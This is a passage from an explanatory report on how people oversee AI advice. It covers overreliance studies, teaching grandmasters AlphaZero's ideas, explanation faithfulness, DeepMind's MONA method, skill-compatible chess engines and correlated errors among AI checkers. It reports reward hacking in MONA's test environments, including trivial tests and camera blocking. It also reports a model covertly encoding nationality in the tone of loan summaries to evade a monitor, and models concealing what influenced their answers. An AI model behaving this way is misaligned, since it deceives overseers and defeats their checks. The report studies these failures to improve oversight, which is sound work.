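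Financial stakes helped a little. When participants earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, those with AI consulted it less and were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. In the next experiment, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while those without AI declined 41% under the same stakes. The results were much the same in the last experiment, where the advice appeared whether or not participants asked for it.

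Sensible delegation may still explain these results. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no reason to suspect that somebody had chosen the questions to make the model fail. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile whenever a person is more than 50% sure, and people who think AI is usually right could reasonably have felt that sure. The experiments also provide little evidence about how people respond to contradiction, since much of the advice gave participants an answer where they had none instead of opposing a belief they held.

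They still matter for oversight, because "I don't know" is often what prompts a further check, such as the doctor's scan.

### Following and rejecting too much at once

A person who can only partly tell good advice from bad will sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, unless she follows nearly everything or nearly nothing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clear figures on both mistakes. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a system that searches medical literature before answering, and could change their own answers.

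The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right (the hit rate), and gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong (the false alarm rate). The gap between these rates shows that the doctors had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

The doctors still did worse than CORA. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors' final answers were right in 608. The doctors kept a correct answer despite wrong advice 31 times and failed to follow correct advice 61 times. To meet the earlier break-even condition, they needed to be about 3.6 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, but they were only about 1.8 times as likely.

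Which mistake a doctor made depended heavily on whether she thought that at least one of the cited sources supported CORA's answer:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Correct contradicting advice followed | Incorrect contradicting advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Apparent support was a useful clue, since CORA was right more often when it was present. But the doctors gave it too much weight, overrelying on advice that seemed well supported and underrelying on advice that did not. Two thirds of the correct advice without apparent support did not change their minds. Some of the counts are small, and the doctors' ratings of the sources may partly reflect whether they already found the answer convincing. If the pattern holds, novel insights are at a disadvantage because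 they have few published sources to cite.

People can also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations, and told them that good feedback from an evaluator could lead to more work. Workers followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and they performed worse. A doctor who worries about looking dependent on a machine might likewise reject advice that she privately believes.

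Most research on this behaviour concerns people with less at stake. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Yaniv's results suggest that experts would discount advice more, at least when they already have a firm opinion, so the overreliance in those papers may not occur among experts.

### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

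Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

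Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept everything it said. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The habit of favouring one's own opinion could produce the same pattern even if everyone were equally good at deciding this, because giving advice too little weight does a lot of harm when the adviser is the better judge but little otherwise.

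Results varied a great deal around these averages. Combinations did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. They did slightly better on creative tasks such as writing, though with only 34 results that gain could be chance. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, and researchers chose tasks that both people and AI could attempt alone.

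Trials have continued to find that doctors do better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of these trials. In one randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In another, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not reliably outperform the model. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs, but they again had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

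These results do not mean that hospitals should remove doctors, because most of the trials used written cases with known answers, which leave out what a doctor can learn by examining or talking to a patient. There is also the opposite danger of following bad advice. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

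### Tests of surprising advice

Almost all of this evidence is about advice in general. A direct test of how people receive novel insights would need an adviser better than the participants, some correct advice that seems wrong to them, and some incorrect advice that seems just as wrong. The distance experiments vary how surprising the advice is, but the advice comes from other students or is made up by a computer. The AI experiments often use a capable adviser, but their results average routine and surprising recommendations together.

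A study of the board game Diplomacy comes closer. In the game, seven players negotiate, write their moves in secret, then reveal them at the same time. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero, Meta's superhuman Diplomacy program, into an adviser. Over 12 games with 41 players, it suggested moves, messages, both or neither, with the setting chosen at random each turn. Cicero also played in the games and won eight.

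Veterans accepted 6.4% of the suggested moves, while novices who barely knew the rules accepted 32.6%. Players tended to gain more points with both kinds of advice than with none, and novices who received it could compete with veterans. This looks like Yaniv's finding again, with experts discounting an adviser better than they were.

However, the 6.4% probably overstates their resistance. The program revised its advice every time a player sent a message, so it produced more than 3,600 sets of suggestions in 1,070 player turns. A veteran who accepted one set each turn would still have left most sets unaccepted. Some suggestions also ignored alliances that the player wanted to keep. Gu and colleagues did not separate surprising moves from ordinary ones, or measure how often the rejected moves were better than the moves players chose.

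Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, used an algorithm to compare the actions of people managing a virtual kitchen with the best possible strategy. The algorithm then chose the single tip that would do most to close the gap. The tips significantly improved performance, and participants combined them with their own experience to find improvements the tips had not mentioned. This is encouraging because such tips contradict common practice by design. But people can try a short rule in a game easily and at little risk, which the doctor cannot do with a blood thinner.

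People may even seek disagreement when they trust an adviser's motives. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers for each of eight everyday dilemmas. In 40% of choices, participants wanted to consult the adviser that argued from the participant's values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. Random choice would give 33%, so the preference is modest. The researchers did not test whether anybody changed their mind.

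Chess would suit a direct test, since the best programs far outplay every human and can supply brilliant moves and plausible blunders. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and found comparatively little work on collaboration between people and AI. A researcher could show grandmasters a mixture of strong moves and blunders, chosen so that both look equally bad to them, and count how many of each they accept.

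## Teaching the overseer or restricting the system

A novel insight looks wrong to an overseer because it depends on something the system has learned and she has not. One way to close that gap is to teach her, so that more of the system's good advice makes sense to her. Another is to restrict the system during training to strategies that people can judge, much as Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods their operators could follow. Restriction gives up some of the insights that teaching tries to keep, in order to avoid errors that nobody would notice.

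### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

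AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers before evaluating it. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to another such list, a vector v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results then measures how strongly the concept is present in the position. To find these vectors, they used the way AlphaZero plans. It explores many continuations and prefers one of them, presumably because the preferred continuation contains more of some concept than the rejected ones. The researchers therefore looked for the simplest v, meaning the one whose entries have the smallest total size, that satisfies

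v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is its list after t moves of a rejected one. When AlphaZero chooses moves to prevent something, the inequality reverses.

Schut and colleagues checked the method by trying a version of it on ideas that people already have. On a standard set of strategic exercises, the inequality held for 92% of the examples they had kept back for testing. To find less familiar ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves.

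Some of the resulting vectors represented well-known ideas or fitted only one position. To remove them, the researchers first tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the vectors. Many of these may never have been general ideas, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

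They then tested for novelty by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games always reproduced it more accurately than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Each grandmaster studied three or four of the surviving concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

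| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

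The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. Luck alone would seldom produce such a large rise if both sets of puzzles were equally hard, but Schut and colleagues say the difficulty may have varied. No control group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from practice. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because in the last phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

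The study is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that top experts can learn a machine's ideas from a few examples, and no evidence that they became better at catching its mistakes. All the lessons used lines that AlphaZero preferred, and only agreement with AlphaZero counted as correct, so players might have improved their scores merely by learning to choose odd-looking moves. A fairer test for an overseer would include plausible blunders. The researchers also chose top grandmasters because they might be just able to understand AlphaZero's ideas, and most overseers lack that advantage.

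### Whether explanations improve judgement

Few overseers have time to study puzzles, so AI systems usually attach an explanation to each recommendation to teach them on the spot. A good explanation should increase people's likelihood of following right advice more than their likelihood of following wrong advice.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could be due to chance. People made slightly better decisions with explanations, but mainly because they agreed more often with a system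 that was usually right. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

The participants gave no answer of their own before seeing the advice, so these figures include people who would have agreed with it anyway.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. They had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Participants still followed the advice more often when they saw the verdicts agree, while seeing them disagree made no difference. Overall, showing the separate verdicts raised the share of wrong advice that people followed from 58.1% to 64.2%. A doctor who sees that a system reached the same diagnosis from a scan and from blood tests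 could make the same mistake if she does not know how much that agreement raises the chance that the diagnosis is right.

The results were less clear in a study where people could hardly check the answers at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of that trace, or arguments written afterwards. The published scores imply these acceptance rates:

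| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative. Their results are more favourable to the traces than this suggests, since traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about two. People who saw traces and people who saw arguments on both sides each judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. But each group had just 25 people judging eight answers each, so these differences are uncertain. Arguments on both sides were the only format that both raised acceptance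 of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by more than about a point.

Mishra and colleagues summarise earlier research, which mostly found that explanations make people agree with AI advice more often without helping them tell right from wrong. They also cite work suggesting that an explanation's value depends on whether a person can check a claim independently, and a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. This fits Grundmann's view that a layperson can object to a contradiction even when she cannot judge the conclusion. An explanation is therefore more useful to the doctor if it points to something she can look up, such as a blood test result, than if it fluently describes the system's overall assessment.

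People may also prefer explanations that help them less. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several formats for presenting a model's reasoning and found that people were better at finding errors with simpler step-by-step reasoning than with the format they preferred. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. If trust depends mostly on agreement, explanations may help least with novel insights, where the overseer starts out disagreeing.

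### When the stated reason is not the real one

Even a sound explanation may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. This does not always matter, since a valid proof establishes a theorem however the author found it. But if the doctor wants to know whether to trust the system with her next patient, she needs to know what its diagnosis depended on. Suppose the system cites a raised blood marker but was really reacting to a type of scanner that the hospital uses mostly for very ill patients. The doctor can confirm that the marker is raised without learning that the system will fail when the hospital replaces the scanner.

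Researchers have found several kinds of mismatch between models' written reasoning and their answers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models learned to solve grade-school maths problems with working that a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working. Models trained on working from unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, although they never produced valid working. The models may have done useful work internally that the text did not record, so these results do not show that they reasoned badly.

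A model's written reasoning also affects its answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting artificial reasoning into the traces of three models, which processed it as their own. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models tended not to disclose this when asked. An overseer who asks a system why it reached a conclusion may therefore get a plausible answer that omits an important influence.

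### How MONA restricts what a system learns

If overseers cannot rely on explanations to reveal a bad strategy, developers can try to stop the system from learning one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to high reward. If the reward does not quite match what the developers want, the system may learn *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the developers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues focus mainly on multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a reward the system collects later, and each action may look harmless by itself.

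Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this kind of planning because it takes all later rewards into account. In situation sᵢ, it favours the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

where the sum covers every later step j up to the end of the task. The letter r stands for reward, E for the expected value, and γ for a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA favours the action that maximises

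rI(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rA(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rI is the immediate reward and rA is the overseer's approval. Her approval is her estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards do not appear. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer foresees and approves.

For example, suppose a system first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and is rewarded when the program passes them. Thorough tests earn 0.90 in the first step and lead to a reward of 0.60 for the program. Trivial tests earn 0.85, but the program then passes them all and earns 1. If later rewards count in full, ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests, because their total is 1.85 and the total for thorough tests is 1.50. Under MONA, the system learns to write thorough tests, because only the rewards of 0.90 and 0.85 count in the first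 step.

The overseer in this example does not need to know that trivial tests are a trick. But if she had mistakenly given them 0.95, MONA would have taught the system to write them. MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, in which one action earns undeserved approval. The persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were mostly of this kind, so MONA would probably not have prevented them. Farquhar and colleagues say the same about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and recommend combining MONA with other methods.

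### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

The first was a real version of the testing example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

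In the loan environment, the same model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, showing that it was still using nationality.

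The model was hiding nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but treated an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion, saying for instance that the income and expenses left "very little disposable income". An overseer reading the second summary would find sensible reasons for caution and no hint that nationality was behind them. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could have without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

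Punishment for mentioning nationality does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality but still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Developers therefore cannot assume that a system's stated reasons are honest just because they never penalised it for stating the real ones.

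The last environment was a simple grid game called Camera Dropbox. The program is meant to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects the box there. It can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The program learned to block the camera when it had a long planning horizon, but not with MONA's one-step horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports original data from a version that trained a neural network, in which 91.5% of games ended in reward hacking under ordinary reinforcement learning and none did under MONA.

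These tests show that the mechanism works when the researchers already know which trick to look for. All three environments are small, and the two with language models have only two steps each. Real tasks may have hundreds of steps, and somebody has to decide how much work counts as one step. If steps are too large, the system can do something harmful within one, and if they are too small, the overseer has to judge a huge number of them.

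### Insights that MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA "will also not learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". They say Move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to reach this way, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

MONA still allows ideas that people could not have thought of themselves. If a coding assistant finds an unusual way to speed up a database and the programmer sees why it should work, she can approve it. MONA excludes only the insights that overseers do not recognise even when they see them. How many insights are lost this way depends on how much easier it is to judge an answer than to find one, which was the point Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about.

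Overseers can try to recover some of the lost insights by basing their approval on better predictions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could consult a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. But traders might notice that the loan summaries secretly convey nationality, and raise the price because they expect a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it. In another experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the model again learned to convey nationality secretly in its summaries. The more closely approval follows actual results, the more MONA resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, in both the insights it finds and the errors it hides.

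Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They suggested more monitoring first, but warned against training a system to satisfy a weak monitor, which they compared to using weak antibiotics that leave resistant bacteria behind. MONA also does not remove bad aims that a system acquired in other ways.

Overseers cannot approve every step of a training run, so a model would have to learn to predict their approval. Heath, an independent researcher, tested this in a small pilot study using Camera Dropbox. With the best learned approval model, the program never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. In most games it failed at the task. Heath attributes this to insufficient training, and the runs were indeed short, at most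 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original study. A program that can barely play is unlikely to discover a way to hack the reward, so the lack of hacking is not very reassuring. The pilot leaves open whether a learned overseer can be good enough to teach useful behaviour without being easy to fool.

### The move that the player cannot follow up

So far this report has considered novel insights that work if the overseer accepts them. But many good recommendations are only the first step of a plan, and somebody has to carry out the rest.

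The "divine move" paradox is a thought experiment that illustrates this. A chess player may ask an AI for the best move once per game. She asks at the critical moment, and the AI gives her the best move available, but it makes no sense to her. She plays it and loses because it leads to a position that the AI would win but that she does not understand.

Suppose the AI's move would win 90% of the time if the AI played the rest of the game, but only 35% of the time if she did. A quieter move would win 75% of the time for the AI and 60% for her. The quieter move is the right advice for her, and refusing the AI's move is not underreliance. Whether a recommendation is correct depends on who will act on it. Similarly, the most effective drug for the doctor's patient may be a poor choice if the doctor's clinic cannot do the daily blood tests it requires.

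Schut and colleagues noticed the same difference between AlphaZero and the grandmasters. AlphaZero searches for the best move assuming both sides will play well, whereas people often choose a continuation in which they are less likely to go wrong. Some answers marked wrong in the study may have been sensible for a human player.

In a harder version of the paradox, no move that the player can understand would win. She must then either accept a likely loss or let the AI play the rest of the game. Handing over control may be fine in chess, but in a hospital or a company it leaves the overseer unable to intervene effectively.

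### Chess engines for weaker partners

In less extreme cases, the system can choose advice its partner is able to use. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess engines to do this. They paired strong engines with Maia, an engine that imitates human players. The version of Maia they mostly used plays like someone at about the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess.

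In a "tag team" game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners cannot consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong partner chooses which type of piece to move, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. The opposing team was always Maia and Leela, a superhuman open-source engine based on AlphaZero.

Hamade and colleagues tried three designs for the strong partner:

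- **Tree** looks ahead using only Maia's own judgement of positions and likely moves.
- **Expector** considers what its partner is likely to do next and picks the option with the best average chance of winning.
- **Attuned** is Leela after further training on games played by Leela and Maia teams.

The scores below are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column shows how the engines did against Leela in ordinary chess, without partners.

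| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 or 4.5 |
| Maia itself | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

Attuned has two scores in the last column because the researchers trained a separate version for each type of game. Expector's score is for its tag-team version.

All three engines were much weaker than Leela when playing alone, but beat it when both sides had weak partners. Being weak was not enough to win, because a team of two Maias lost badly. In tag-team games, Expector's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, slightly more than the 1.16 for Leela's moves. But Expector's weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21.

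This difference overstates how much Expector helped its partner, because Expector also set traps for the weak player on the other team. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57.0%. A doctor's adviser has no opponent to trick, so 57.0% is the better guide to how much this approach could help her. The traps also show a risk, because a system that can predict a weaker player's mistakes can exploit that player as well as help.

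The engines' results also depended on how well they could predict their partner's moves. Expector scored only 44.0% when its partner was a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but played in a very different style. It did better with models of 23 individual Lichess players, whose moves it predicted using a general model of players at about the same level. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23. None of these partners was a real person, so nobody yet knows whether people would benefit as much.

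A skill-compatible engine solves a different problem from MONA. It ensures that the weaker partner can carry on from its moves, but not that she can tell whether they are good. It also learns from results, which is safe in chess because the rules define winning exactly. If a hospital trained a system this way with a faulty measure of success, the system might learn to steer doctors towards plans that were easy to follow and scored well for the wrong reasons.

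### Which errors and insights matter more

The choice between these approaches depends on what an undetected error and a missed insight would cost. Suppose that a share q of the strategies that overseers cannot understand are harmful, and that each harmful one costs k times as much as each good one would gain over the best strategy they do understand. Restricting the system is then worthwhile if

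k > (1−q) / q

If 10% of these strategies are harmful, restricting the system is worthwhile only if a harmful strategy is more than nine times as bad as a missed insight. If 1% are harmful, it has to be more than 99 times as bad. Restricting AlphaGo would have been a mistake, because losing a game of Go to a blunder is no worse than failing to win one with a brilliant move, and the final score shows how often the program's strange moves work.

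For many other tasks nobody knows q, because the errors that matter are the ones people miss. Ordinary reinforcement learning may also raise q, since a system that searches widely for high reward is more likely to find flaws in how people measure success. Restricting the system therefore makes most sense when the reward is unreliable and a single hidden error could do lasting damage, as when an AI agent can change a hospital's records or security settings on its own. The overseers would lose some clever ways of running the hospital's network, but most of those are not worth the risk.

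Teaching makes more sense when missing an insight has serious consequences and people can test what they learn. Suppose a system finds that ordinary chest scans show a sign of blood clots that no textbook mentions. Researchers could show radiologists examples, ask them to judge new scans and compare their answers with later diagnoses. The lessons would take time, but each radiologist could then use the sign for thousands of patients, even when the system is unavailable. Teaching makes less sense when a decision is one-off or urgent, as when the doctor needs a scan of the chest-pain patient that afternoon.

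When the overseer has to carry out a plan or take over halfway through, she needs advice that fits her abilities, even if a better plan exists. The loss can be small when a good simple plan is available, as it often was in the chess games. The loss is greater when only a complicated treatment would save the patient, and then it may be better to refer the patient to a hospital that can provide it.

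The officials considering earlier cancer screening face a harder choice, because either mistake could harm many patients. A system trained to propose only steps that officials can judge might still suggest a trial in the younger age group, because officials can see why a trial would be useful without believing that screening will work. If screening works, patients would get the benefit some years late. Restricting the system may therefore delay the benefits of insights that people can test in stages, rather than permanently lose them.

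Teaching overseers can also reduce the number of good ideas that a restriction blocks, because overseers who understand more can approve more. A grandmaster who had studied AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 might approve it during training, but would have marked it down before studying it. But if the system supplies the lessons, it also influences what its overseers will approve. A mistaken lesson could then lead them to approve the errors that the restriction was meant to keep out, so people need to test the lessons against results that the system does not control.

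## Using other AI systems as checkers

Teaching overseers and judging a system's steps both take people's time, and AI systems already produce work faster than people can review it. Other AI systems could do much of the scrutiny. Unlike a proof assistant, which checks work against fixed rules, an AI system that reviews a diagnosis or a military plan uses judgement it learned from data, and that judgement can be wrong.

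Developers can ask several independently built systems the same question and act only if the answers agree, or have a second system look for flaws in the first one's answer. They can also have two systems argue for different answers in front of a person, who then decides.

### The AI-command dilemma

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, argue for using agreement between AI systems as a check. They start in 1863, during the American Civil War, when the Union general Ulysses S. Grant was trying to capture Vicksburg, a city on the Mississippi. He planned to leave his supply lines behind, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. Military doctrine stressed secure supply lines, and Grant's fellow general William Tecumseh Sherman predicted defeat. Sherman followed his orders anyway, and Grant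 captured the city.

Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to recommend plans that look as reckless to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman. A commander who accepts such a plan acts on advice she does not understand. If she rejects it, she may lose to an enemy who accepts similar advice. They call this the *AI-command dilemma*. They doubt explanations can resolve it, because a system may give a comforting account unrelated to its actual calculations, and nobody has time to check it in battle.

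Their example supports a narrower point than the one they draw from it. Sherman understood Grant's plan but doubted it would work. He deferred to Grant because he knew him from experience and trusted him. People also remember Vicksburg because the plan worked, so we can't infer from it how often plans that horrify a competent general succeed.

Hill and Blair propose two automatic gates between the AI systems and the commander:

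- **Calibration by consensus:** several independently developed systems analyse the same problem, and a recommendation gains trust only if their outputs match closely enough.
- **Calibration by disagreement:** conflicting outputs prompt people to look for hidden bias, odd data or unpredictable behaviour before anyone acts.

### Testing the artillery analogy

Both checks come from artillery. A mission goes ahead only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance. Gunners still expect their first shots to miss, so they observe where the shells land and correct their aim.

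Comparing calculations works well in gunnery because everyone uses the same method to find a single right answer. Most differences come from slips, such as a mistyped number, and two people seldom make the same slip. Comparing AI systems should also catch slips, such as a misread map. But there is no agreed method for planning a campaign, and two good plans may have nothing in common, so two systems can recommend different plans without either being wrong.

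The analogy is even weaker when the AI systems disagree. Gunners measure how far the shell fell from the target, but a commander whose AI systems recommend different campaigns can see only how far apart the recommendations are, not which is closer to the best plan.

A correct insight that only one system reaches fails the consensus test. If Grant and Sherman had been the two systems, the Vicksburg plan would have gone to a human reviewer, who would have faced the original dilemma. Consensus can still let through an insight that surprises people if the other systems also reach it. KataGo later chose AlphaGo's Move 37 too, after one other exchange, so a Go player who waited for two strong programs to agree might have accepted the move.

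### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 faulty recommendations, each misses 100. If their mistakes are independent, the second checker catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, and only 10, or 1% of the total, get past both. If they fail on exactly the same cases, all 100 get through and the second checker adds nothing.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. With two miss rates of 10%, the formula for shared errors that Gorbett and colleagues use becomes

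share of errors that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the checkers' mistakes. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, almost four times the rate for independent checkers.

Checkers also reject correct advice. Suppose each wrongly rejects 10% of it, and the system they check is right 99% of the time. In 10,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. If everything that either checker rejects goes to the overseer, the results are:

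| Checkers | Errors let through | Errors sent to the overseer | Correct advice sent to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| Two, independent | 1 | 99 | 1,881 |
| Two, failing on the same cases | 10 | 90 | 990 |

Independent checkers catch more errors, but they also flag almost twice as much correct advice for the overseer to judge. She now has 1,980 disputed cases, of which only 5% are errors. Novel insights are probably overrepresented among the correct ones. If each checker independently rejects half of all novel insights, three quarters of those insights will reach her with at least one objection.

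### How often AI systems fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement may be because certain wrong options are more tempting. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, and people would choose accurate models as checkers.

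Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

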